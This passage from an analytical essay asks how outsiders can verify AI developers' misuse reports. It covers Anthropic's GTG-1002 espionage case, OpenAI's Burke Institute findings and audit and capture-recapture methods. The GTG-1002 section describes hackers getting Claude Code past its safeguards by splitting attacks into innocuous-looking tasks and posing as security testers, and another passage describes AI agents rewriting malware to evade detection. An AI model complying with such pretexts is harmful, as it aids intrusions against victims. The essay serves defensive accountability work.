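| The ban held | Whether public activity continues | New accounts that resemble the old ones |
| The developer left out nothing comparable | Nothing | The full list of investigations |

### How much of the hacking did Claude do?

The most disputed misuse report so far is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into organisations' networks. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002.

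The hackers had built software that divided each attack into small tasks, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to several copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate on its own. The hackers also told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, including the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of data to take.

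Anthropic wrote that the group had targeted roughly 30 organisations and that it had confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins. It named none of them, so readers can't ask the victims what happened. Two press articles don't match Anthropic's account. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reported at least 30 breaches, while heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reported that the attack had been prevented.

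Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the "tactical" work, based on the number, speed and pattern of the requests. At times they came at several operations per second. No person can type that fast, so the speed is good evidence that the hackers had automated much of their work, but it doesn't explain how Anthropic arrived at the percentage.

Anthropic attributed 10% to 20% of the work to people overall, but two of its examples show a smaller share by time. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to 20 minutes. At the midpoints of these ranges, people did 4% or 5% of the work by time. Anthropic must therefore have counted something other than time, or included more human work than the examples show.

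The estimate also seems to exclude the work of building the software. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that this was the hardest part and that people did it. Suppose an attack takes 100 hours, Claude does 85 of them, and the hackers first spent 200 hours building the software. Claude did 85% of the attack but only 28% of the whole project. If the hackers use the software for ten such attacks, Claude's share of the project rises to 71%. All three percentages are correct, but they give readers very different impressions of how much the hackers needed Claude.

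Some of Claude's results were also worthless. They included passwords that didn't work and public information presented as important discoveries, so the hackers had to check them. Anthropic deserves credit for including these failures, which make its headline claim less impressive. Klein estimated that the campaign would have needed a team of about ten people without AI. That is a more useful measure of AI's contribution than the share of tasks it performed, but outsiders can't check it either.

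Anthropic's reasons for blaming China are only partly public, and Klein said he couldn't reveal all the evidence. He cited similarities to the servers and methods of earlier Chinese state hackers, and targets that would have interested China's Ministry of State Security. The hackers also mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Office hours are weak evidence on their own, because hackers can imitate them.

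Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely monitored American model when they had private models of their own. She suggested that they may have wanted attention. A later Anthropic report, from September 2026, makes the choice look less strange. It describes a Chinese military researcher who used Claude alongside a model on a private network, and several Chinese security offices that used Claude for routine surveillance. But these cases also come from Anthropic, so they can't settle a dispute about its reliability.

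### The missing indicators

Kevin Beaumont, a British cybersecurity researcher, objected that the GTG-1002 report contained no indicators of compromise and that the hackers used only familiar techniques that security products could already detect. "In terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report," he wrote. A security specialist known as djnn also criticized the report, saying it should help others find the attack in their own networks. Such reports normally list web domains, file fingerprints and the hackers' tools, according to The Stack. Anthropic mentioned network scanners and password crackers but didn't say which ones.

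Others questioned Anthropic's motives, though their accusations don't disprove the attack it reported. The security researcher Daniel Card called the report a "marketing stunt". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. LeCun had an interest too, because Meta had released its own open-weight models.

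Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, but hadn't wanted to make them public. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that the investigation helped nobody, and Anthropic had also notified affected organisations. But a hospital without such an agreement had no indicators to search for, and readers couldn't use the private indicators to test Anthropic's claims.

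Secrecy can protect an investigation, since hackers may abandon a server once they see its address in a report. But these hackers already knew that Anthropic had banned them. File fingerprints would probably have been of limited use because the group relied on open-source tools that honest security testers also run. Its server addresses could have been more useful to organisations checking whether they had been targeted.

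Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack, but wrote that outsiders still didn't know which tasks AI had really accelerated, how often people had to intervene or how reliable Claude's work was. She wanted details such as prompts, code samples and failures. Beaumont's indicators would help a defender find the attack, but they wouldn't show how much Claude contributed. The prompts and failures Easterly asked for would be better evidence of that.

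Security companies see attacks from the victim's side. In October 2025, Volexity published a report, with indicators, on a hacking group it believed was using AI. It could study the attacks directly but had to infer the use of AI from their pace, their variety and some nonsensical decisions. Anthropic could see its model at work but knew less about what happened in the victims' networks. A joint report could therefore support claims that neither company could establish alone.

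Defenders still found a use for Anthropic's report. MITRE, a non-profit that maintains a widely used catalogue of hacking techniques, added the campaign to the catalogue and matched it to more than 20 techniques. A security team can check whether its software would detect each one. However, the entry repeats Anthropic's account of what the hackers did, so it does not independently confirm that account.

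### What the September 2026 report added

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic partly answered the complaint about indicators by providing them for five of the six main hacking cases and most of the influence operations in the report. The indicators include internet addresses that hackers used, Telegram groups that received stolen data, and the domains of fake news sites.

The exception among the hacking cases is the group that included two Chinese computing students. It found previously unknown flaws in a major security product, but Anthropic didn't name the product. Withholding the name is sensible if the maker hasn't yet fixed the flaws, since other hackers could look for them, but customers can't tell whether they are exposed.

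Some of the published indicators would be little use to an ordinary security team. For a Chinese operation that monitored religious groups, Anthropic describes the types of target, the document templates and the official vocabulary. Another AI developer could search its users' requests for these, but a church couldn't use them to find out whether the operation had a file on its leaders. Anthropic also kept some details for partners. It published only a sample of the French advertising agency's roughly 70 fake news sites, with the full list available separately. It gave information about the dating apps' publishers directly to Apple and Google.

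The report answers Easterly less fully. Anthropic describes how the hackers organised their AI agents, lists instructions the hackers gave them and includes examples of refusals. It also distinguishes attacks in which a person directed every step from those that ran for days with little supervision, and notes that some of the worst break-ins were directed step by step. But its claim that single operators did work that once required whole teams rests on its own judgement. To check it, a reader would need to know what similar hackers achieved without AI in the same time.

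Indicators can also become obsolete quickly. The Russian group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware and, if so, rewrite it until they no longer did. Changing a single character in a file changes its fingerprint, so a fingerprint that Anthropic published might match only an abandoned version.

Descriptions of behaviour are harder to evade. Microsoft (2026) published a search for programs and compressed files that appear on a computer within two minutes of its connecting to a public Wi-Fi network. The search can find a rewritten version of the malware if the hackers deliver it in the same way. As Microsoft warned, the search also finds harmless downloads, so someone has to examine the results.

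### Experts who had never heard of their institute

OpenAI's August 2026 report on the International Burke Institute is much easier to check. OpenAI examined 36 articles that the institute's website linked to its supposed experts, and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. The report gives links to some of the originals, so anyone can compare them. One article on migration appeared under the name and photograph of Kate Howell, an Australian professor of food science.

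Reporters then asked people listed on the website about their connection to the institute. Susan Ariel Aaronson, a professor at George Washington University, said she had none, according to *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Some of the other listed experts had died before the institute existed. At least three current and former experts at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, had never heard of it, according to *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* (Brandt). UNICEF denied being a partner.

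This is strong corroboration because these people knew firsthand whether they had joined the institute. After OpenAI's report, the website also replaced Howell's name with that of Kate Hooper, one of the article's real authors.

The institute rejected the accusations. The Jerusalem Post quotes its claim to maintain a library "with full source attribution", which the Howell article contradicts. The institute argued more convincingly that other people's use of its publications doesn't prove that it worked with them. Its use of false experts shows that it deceived its readers, but not that Russians ran it.

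The public evidence for a Russian connection is weaker. One article on the website called Germany's former government the "Svetofor coalition". Germans call it the traffic-light coalition, and *svetofor* means traffic light in Russian and several other Slavic languages. The phrase suggests a translation from one of those languages, but not necessarily Russian. OpenAI also reported that the ChatGPT users wrote their requests in Russian and very likely worked from Russia, but readers can't check this. OpenAI acknowledged that it didn't know how these users were related to the institute or to the few people in Israel who seemed to represent it.

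Readers can check some of what OpenAI wrote about the campaign's reach. Most posts had few views, while the Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 subscribers each. These numbers are public, but they don't show how many subscribers were real people. The website kept publishing after the bans, but its articles hadn't come from ChatGPT, so this doesn't show whether the banned users returned to OpenAI.

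### Three views of the hotel Wi-Fi attacks

Anthropic's case against GTG-20006 has the best technical corroboration. The group broke into at least three companies that run Wi-Fi for hotels and redirected guests' internet traffic to its own servers. Guests then saw false instructions that led them to install malware. In a report of July 31, 2026, Microsoft attributed the attacks to a group it calls Storm-2945.

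Smaller details also match. Anthropic lists malware called CloudSyncSvc. The malware Microsoft analysed disguised itself as "Cloud Sync Service", and the hackers controlled it through a panel labelled "CloudSync Console". Both companies also describe malware that stops a victim's security software from receiving updates.

The two accounts are not fully independent, because Anthropic and OpenAI helped with Microsoft's investigation, and Microsoft thanked them for it. But Microsoft also examined the malware and the servers behind it, so it had evidence beyond what Anthropic had seen on Claude. The security company ReliaQuest had reported some of the same activity on July 23. It found compromised Wi-Fi systems in several American cities, India and Saudi Arabia, according to SecurityBrief Asia. Together, the three accounts leave little doubt that the attacks happened.

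The companies were less certain about who did it. ReliaQuest thought the methods resembled those of APT28, a group linked to Russian military intelligence, but declined to blame it without stronger evidence, such as shared servers. Microsoft judged that Storm-2945 was part of Midnight Blizzard, which the American and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Anthropic had evidence consistent with Microsoft's judgment and identified one operator as a Russian speaker. All this points towards Russia, but similar methods don't reliably show which Russian agency was responsible.

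ReliaQuest and Anthropic also identified different victims. ReliaQuest found traffic from organisations in finance, law, health care, energy and retail, which suggested that the hackers were targeting business travellers in general. Anthropic found that the hackers were particularly interested in Ukrainian officials and drone manufacturers. The two companies could both be right if the hackers collected data from many guests and then pursued the few who interested them.

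Outside evidence is weakest on what AI contributed. Microsoft wrote that AI supported "a significant portion" of the operations but didn't measure how much it helped. The clearest technical sign in its report is one program's consistent style and unusually full comments, which suggested that AI might have written it, though a careful human programmer could have written it the same way.

### Leads that others acted on

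Because people who misuse AI often combine several companies' models, a developer may need outside leads to see a whole operation. Anthropic began investigating the Russian-run radio operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from INPACT and its All Eyes on Wagner project, which investigates Russian mercenaries. The project had already shown that the Wagner Group created and funded the station, and it helped Anthropic confirm who was involved.

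In another case, earlier journalism supports Anthropic's attribution of misuse to the company S2T. In 2023 the reporting network Forbidden Stories described a brochure for S2T's surveillance products, which it had found among leaked files from the Colombian military. In 2026 Anthropic caught someone using Claude to build a system that closely matched the brochure. The new case also suggests that S2T was still developing such products.

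The recipients' later actions are the best evidence that these exchanges help defenders. According to Brandt, Meta reviewed OpenAI's information about the Burke Institute campaign and then disrupted related activity on Facebook and Instagram. Meta also discovered that the operators had tried to place invented research papers by fictitious authors on genuine academic websites, a finding that wasn't in OpenAI's report. OpenAI's tip about the Kenyan propagandist had a similar result at Anthropic.

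Meta received its information directly from OpenAI, so its success is evidence for sharing information rather than for publishing it. Publication helps people the developer wouldn't think to contact. Aaronson would not have learned that the institute was using her name if a reporter hadn't followed up OpenAI's report. Brandt, who once led the US government's centre on foreign influence, argues that AI developers should publish regularly, as social media companies do, partly to give journalists and researchers such leads. Researchers also need a way to find old cases, and Malpedia, a German reference library on malware, indexes Anthropic's reports by group name.

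Indexing a report doesn't show that it prevented an attack. A company that blocks a listed address may never learn whether anyone would have used it, and it has little reason to tell the developer. Public warnings can also arrive late. Microsoft had been watching the hotel Wi-Fi attacks since early May 2026, but ReliaQuest's report didn't appear until July 23, and Microsoft published its own eight days later. A company without access to private warnings could have sent staff to affected hotels for more than two months before it knew what to look for.

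## What would let outsiders verify enforcement?

The best check on a developer's enforcement would be an independent audit of randomly chosen accounts, including accounts the developer never banned. Auditors could estimate how many bans were mistaken and how much misuse the developer missed. Only an experiment could show whether publicity deters anyone. No law yet clearly requires either, although American financial regulators and the EU already use some of these methods.

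The weaker tools take few resources and reveal little about users, but the stronger ones require developers to show outsiders private information or give up some control over what they publish.

| Tool, from weakest to strongest | What it can establish | Main cost to privacy or security |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Totals with fixed definitions | Trends in bans, appeals, reversals and returns, if the totals are true | Very low |
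| A public record of each ban | Whether the totals match the individual decisions | Misusers could study the records to learn what triggers a ban |
| Inspections | Whether staff follow written rules and keep accurate records | Inspectors learn how the developer detects misuse |
| Audits of random samples | How many bans are wrong, and how much misuse goes unpunished | Auditors read conversations, most of them innocent |
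| Capture-recapture | Roughly how much misuse there is in total | Two organisations have to match suspects' identities |
| Randomised publicity | Whether publicising bans reduces misuse | Some public warnings come later |

### Bans, appeals, reversals and returns

Anthropic already publishes some totals. It banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), and 1.45 million in the previous six months. Its *Platform Security* (2025) reported 1.1 million banned accounts for the second half of 2024.

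Readers can't tell what caused the jump, because Anthropic doesn't break the bans down by reason. It may also have started counting more kinds of ban. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) mentioned only breaches of the Usage Policy, the company's rules against harmful uses. Later versions also mention breaches of the terms of service and use from unsupported regions. The 11.4 million bans could therefore cover hackers, people in China asking harmless questions, and the large pools of accounts that companies opened to copy Claude.

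Fixed definitions would make such totals easier to interpret:

- **Bans.** The developer would count accounts and operators separately, and give the reason. Alibaba's first pool would then count as nearly 5,000 accounts but one operator.
- **Appeals.** Each appeal would belong to the period of the ban, so that readers could calculate what share of banned users appealed.
- **Reversals.** The developer would separate its own mistakes from second chances for people who did break the rules.
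- **Returns.** A return would mean a new account that the developer links to a banned user within a fixed time, such as 90 days.

Definitions sometimes have to change. When the SEC stopped counting certain reports and contempt cases as enforcement actions in 2013, it published that year's total under both the old definition (686) and the new one (676). These figures come from *Securities and Exchange Commission* (2019), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

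Even well-defined appeals reveal only some mistaken bans. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. That is 10.6% of appeals, up from 3.3% in the previous six months. Anthropic may have made more mistakes or reviewed appeals more generously. If 10.6% of all 11.4 million bans were mistaken, it would have wrongly banned 1.2 million accounts. The true number is probably lower, because people with a good case have more reason to appeal. But it could be far above 42,000, since many honest users may not have appealed.

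An auditor could measure how many returning users a developer fails to recognise by having authorised testers get banned and then open new accounts. Suppose the developer recognises 20 of 80 testers, or 25%. If it has recorded 15 returns for every 100 banned users, the true figure is about 60 per 100. Criminals may hide better than testers do, which would make the true figure higher.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives developers credit for disclosing how often they enforce their usage policies. But it scores what companies disclose, so a developer could earn credit for a figure nobody has checked.

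### Matching totals with individual decisions

A total is easier to check when each decision behind it has its own record. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms such as Facebook to promptly send their content moderation decisions, with reasons, to a public database run by the European Commission, according to *Automated Transparency* (2024). Large platforms also publish totals, so researchers can compare them with the database.

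Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, did this for eight platforms in the second half of 2025, the first period in which the reports had to follow a standard template. All eight had substantial inconsistencies. Some of the largest involved content that platforms had acted against on their own initiative for breaking their terms:

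| Platform | Actions in its own report | Actions in the EU database |
| --- | --- | --- |
| YouTube, excluding adverts | 29.95 million | 0.17 million |
| Snapchat | 19.79 million | 0.69 million |
| LinkedIn | 4.01 million | 0.15 million |
| TikTok | 258.69 million | 169.18 million |
| Facebook | 171.81 million | 183.87 million |

YouTube reported more than 170 times as many actions as it entered in the database. Platforms may have counted actions differently for their reports and for the database, so the gaps don't prove that any of them lied. X's report was so much better than its database entries that Trujillo and colleagues suspect separate teams prepared the two.

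*The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) examined 353 million records from the database's first 100 days and also found widespread inconsistencies, with X the worst. In late 2025, X was still reporting that it made almost every decision without automation and on the day the content appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible.

The comparison also can't reveal an action that a platform left out of both sources. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) points out that self-reporting "allows a selective disclosure of information".

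A similar database of AI bans could list only the date, the reason, the method of detection and the result of any appeal, without names or conversations. Even these entries could help misusers if they appeared immediately. Someone could open 50 accounts, use each one differently, and then look up which ones the developer had caught and how. A delay of six months would make the entries much less useful to misusers.

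The most convincing cross-check uses records the developer doesn't control. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the American clearing house for reports of child sexual abuse. Readers can only add up the three categories Anthropic lists, which come to 14,825 and leave 254 reports unexplained, but NCMEC can compare the 15,079 with the number it received. Banks, police forces and other developers could also confirm how many warnings a developer had sent them, without identifying anyone.

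### Inspecting the inspectors

The SEC examines how well FINRA does its work (GAO, 2024), and the law requires the GAO to report on that oversight every three years.

The extra layer has proved useful. In 2021 the GAO examined 69 SEC reviews of FINRA and found them not rigorous enough (InvestmentNews, *GAO recommends SEC tighten oversight of Finra*, 2021). It recommended better performance measures and better tracking of the problems the SEC found. The SEC introduced new measures in 2022 and later reported meeting its goals, including one for findings that FINRA had agreed to correct. That is weak evidence of improvement, because FINRA could agree to correct a problem without fixing it.

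The public version of the GAO's latest review omits information the SEC considered sensitive. Inspectors of an AI developer could similarly study its detection methods and publish only their conclusions. Readers would then have to trust the inspectors, so it would matter who chose and paid them.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, has inspected how exchanges discipline their traders. Its staff typically examine the previous twelve months, review the exchange's documents and systems, interview compliance staff and write a detailed report, according to the CFTC's *Designated Contract Markets (DCMs)*. In 2017 the CFTC reviewed four exchanges and found experienced staff and a "generally adequate disciplinary program". It recommended better documentation and also made recommendations about warning letters and the monitoring of suspensions.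 A suspension achieves little if the trader keeps trading unnoticed, and an AI developer's account ban has the same weakness.

An inspector can also check how figures get from a company's files into its public reports. The GAO's 2019 review found that the SEC's enforcement division had written rules for recording cases, and the division's specialists were supposed to compare the entries with court documents. But the division had no written procedure for preparing its annual report. Its two directors chose which statistics and achievements to include, a contractor extracted the numbers, and staff checked them informally. Staff said there was no written procedure because the report was voluntary. The SEC agreed to write one. The GAO did not test the data, so its review does not show whether the figures were right.

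Misuse reports are mostly voluntary too. A developer could adopt a written rule for choosing cases, such as publishing every operation with more than 100 known victims, and let an inspector confirm that it followed the rule. Outsiders would then know that the developer had not hidden any case that met the rule, even if they never saw the smaller ones. The inspector could also check for double counting, which inflated the SEC's totals.

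### What 300 accounts can prove

Auditors can't find unrecorded misuse by inspecting records. They have to examine accounts and choose them at random, because a developer that chooses the accounts can select the ones it handled best.

Suppose an auditor reviews 300 randomly chosen bans and finds that every one was justified. If 1% of all bans were mistaken, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. The auditor can therefore be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. When a sample contains no errors, a shortcut called the rule of three gives approximately the same upper limit by dividing 3 by the number of cases. If three of the 300 bans were mistaken, the best estimate of the error rate would be 1% and the upper limit about 2.6%.

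A sample of 300 is almost as informative for 11.4 million bans as for 100,000, because the total hardly matters when it is much larger than the sample. However, with 11.4 million bans, an error rate of 1% would mean 114,000 wrongly banned accounts.

Auditors under the DSA have often used smaller samples. *Doing Audits Right* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) compared the first audits of large platforms and search engines. The accounting firm EY gave the example of testing 25 cases when there were more than 250, and at least 40 if it found a problem. KPMG and Deloitte gave less detail about their samples. Finding no errors in 25 cases rules out only error rates above about 11%. A developer that got 5% of its bans wrong would have a 28% chance of passing such a test with no errors. A sample of this size can help show that a procedure usually works but is too small to measure a low error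 rate.

Auditors also have to sample accounts that the developer left alone. Otherwise, a developer could get a perfect score by banning only the most obvious offenders. YouTube reported that 86% of the user content its automated moderation identified as violations really did break the rules, but that its recall, the share of all violations it found, was only 0.15%. An auditor who checked only the items it had caught would have thought the software fairly reliable. Trujillo and colleagues question how to interpret the recall figure, since YouTube reported almost perfect recall for adverts.

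Some platforms already estimate how many violations they miss. YouTube has people review random samples of videos, although Sekwenz and colleagues note that it doesn't disclose the sample size. Snapchat takes random samples every day and reports a margin of error of five percentage points.

Serious AI misuse is probably too rare to measure well with a simple random sample. Suppose 100 million accounts remain open and an auditor finds no misuse in 300 of them. As many as 1 million could still belong to misusers. The auditor can get a better estimate by sampling suspicious and ordinary accounts separately, a method called stratified sampling. Suppose the developer's software flags 1 million accounts as suspicious. If the auditor finds misuse in 15 of 300 of these, or 5%, that suggests about 50,000 misusers. If the auditor finds none in 3,000 of the other 99 million accounts, that group contains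 at most about 99,000 misusers. The total is then roughly 50,000 to 150,000, before allowing for sampling error in the suspicious group.

This audit would expose the conversations of thousands of people who had done nothing wrong. Auditors could reduce the harm by working on the developer's premises, using software to remove names, and taking away only totals. But if they read only short excerpts, they could miss misuse, which may be visible only across a whole conversation or several accounts. The hackers in the GTG-1002 case, for example, divided their attacks into tasks that looked legitimate.

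Auditors may also disagree about what counts as misuse. Sekwenz and colleagues recommend that at least two people judge each case separately and that a panel of experts settle disagreements. Publishing how often the reviewers disagreed would show readers how much the result depended on judgement.

### Estimating the misuse that nobody found

Ecologists use a method called capture-recapture to count animals they can't all see. They might catch some fish in a lake, mark and release them, and later catch a second batch. If 40% of the second batch have marks, the first catch probably contained about 40% of the fish in the lake.

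The same reasoning works for scam networks. Suppose a developer's software finds 200 networks in a year. Banks and messaging services separately identify 150 that used the developer's model, and 60 networks appear on both lists. The software found 60 of the outsiders' 150, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all networks, there were 200 ÷ 0.4, or 500. The general formula is

total = (number on first list × number on second list) ÷ number on both lists

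The two lists contain 290 different networks (200 + 150 − 60), so about 210 escaped everyone.

The estimate is reliable only if the lists are independent, meaning that being on one list makes a network no more likely to be on the other. In practice, careless criminals are easier for everyone to catch. Suppose there are really 1,000 networks, of which 200 are careless and 800 careful. The software catches 160 careless networks and 40 careful ones, while outsiders catch 120 and 30. The lists are still 200 and 150 networks long, but they now share about 97 or 98, almost all of them careless. The formula gives a total of about 308, less than a third of the true number. A developer that trusted this total would think its software had caught 65% of the networks when it had caught 20%.

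The estimate will instead be too high if the lists overlap too little. This happens when the software mostly finds hackers and the outsiders mostly report romance scammers, or when investigators fail to recognise one network under two names.

A developer can reduce these errors by making separate estimates for different kinds of misuse and by adding a third list. It also has to keep one source's findings from influencing the other's list. For example, it can act on a bank's tip at once, but it should record whether its software had already flagged the network. These steps don't help with networks so careful that no source could detect them. When the same networks are easy for every source to find, it is therefore often safest to treat the result as a minimum.

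To match the lists, someone has to compare phone numbers, payment details or email addresses. Scrambling them first offers limited protection, because a computer can try every possible phone number until one matches. A trusted third party could do the matching and give each side only the totals.

### Letting chance decide which bans to publicise

To find out whether publicity deters misusers, a developer would have to choose at random which bans to publicise, or when. Otherwise it would probably publicise the most striking cases, and misuse might later fall for reasons related to what made them striking, not because of the publicity.

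The developer could define 40 groups of misusers who have little contact with one another, such as romance scammers writing in Vietnamese and sellers of fake reviews in Turkish. It would ban offenders in all 40 as usual. An outside researcher would randomly choose 20 groups whose bans the developer would publicize immediately, in the languages and forums those misusers read. The developer would wait six months to publicize bans in the other 20. Randomizing individual bans wouldn't work as well, because a report on one scam ring could also frighten rings whose bans stayed secret. Bans would remove offenders from both sets of groups, so incapacitation should affect them about equally.

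The researcher would then count misuse attempts by people the developer had never banned. Suppose these fall from 100 to 85 a week in the average group with publicity, and from 100 to 95 in the average group without it. Publicity would account for a drop of about 10 a week. The developer would have to leave its detection software unchanged during the experiment, or use random samples, because better detection could look like more misuse. Banks and rival developers would also need to count attempts, since misusers might just have moved elsewhere.

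Forty groups would probably be too few to detect a 10% drop in misuse. If the change in misuse typically varies by about 20 percentage points from group to group, an experiment of that size could reliably detect only drops of about 18% or more. Detecting a 9% drop would take about 160 groups. A small experiment could therefore reveal an effect as large as the one that followed the booter seizures of December 2022, but finding no effect wouldn't prove that publicity was useless.

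Delaying reports could also leave victims unwarned. The developer could limit this harm by immediately giving banks, platforms and security teams the indicators for every group, and by excluding any case that needed an urgent public warning. Sharing the indicators for every group would help separate deterrence from the benefit of informing defenders. The researcher should publish the plan in advance and control the random choices, so that the developer couldn't delay embarrassing cases or bury a disappointing result.

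A warning inside the chatbot would be easier to test than a published report, because the developer could show a notice about recent bans to a random half of the users whose requests begin to resemble fraud. That would measure the effect of a direct warning, though not of a report.

### What the law allows

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of the most capable models must reduce "systemic risks" and report serious incidents to the authorities. The Commission could therefore ask how a developer detects customers who plan large cyberattacks or biological weapons. But the Act doesn't require developers to publish data on bans, appeals or banned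 users who return, and an ordinary romance scam is probably too small to count as a systemic risk.

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) may give outsiders more access to OpenAI. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties. These include independent audits and giving approved researchers data on systemic risks (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*).

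It is unclear how much of ChatGPT these duties cover. The designation is based on its search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, while scammers and propagandists mostly use ChatGPT to write. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that OpenAI may also have to assess the chat function as a "related system". If they are right, a researcher studying election manipulation could have a good case for requesting data on banned propagandists. But OpenAI's bans may never appear in the EU database, because the duty to submit individual decisions applies to online platforms rather than search engines.

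Anthropic also reports under the DSA, but only on some features of Claude.ai. Its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says the EU's templates don't always suit such a service. A template designed for reporting removed posts has no obvious place for a scam that a user planned in a private conversation.

American state laws mostly address much larger harms. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state, and it protects whistleblowers. But it defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, and the Poipet scams would fall far short of that. New York's RAISE Act also focuses on severe harm. State attorneys general can sue a company for misleading consumers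 and obtain internal records through the courts, but a lawsuit covers only the matters in dispute and isn't a regular audit.

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, studied laws that make developers describe their training data, such as California's AB 2013. They found that the required information often doesn't serve the law's stated goals, that regulators struggle to check it, and that disclosure may not change what developers do. A new law on misuse reporting could easily fail in the same ways. If it required only the number of bans, a developer could comply without revealing how much misuse it had missed.
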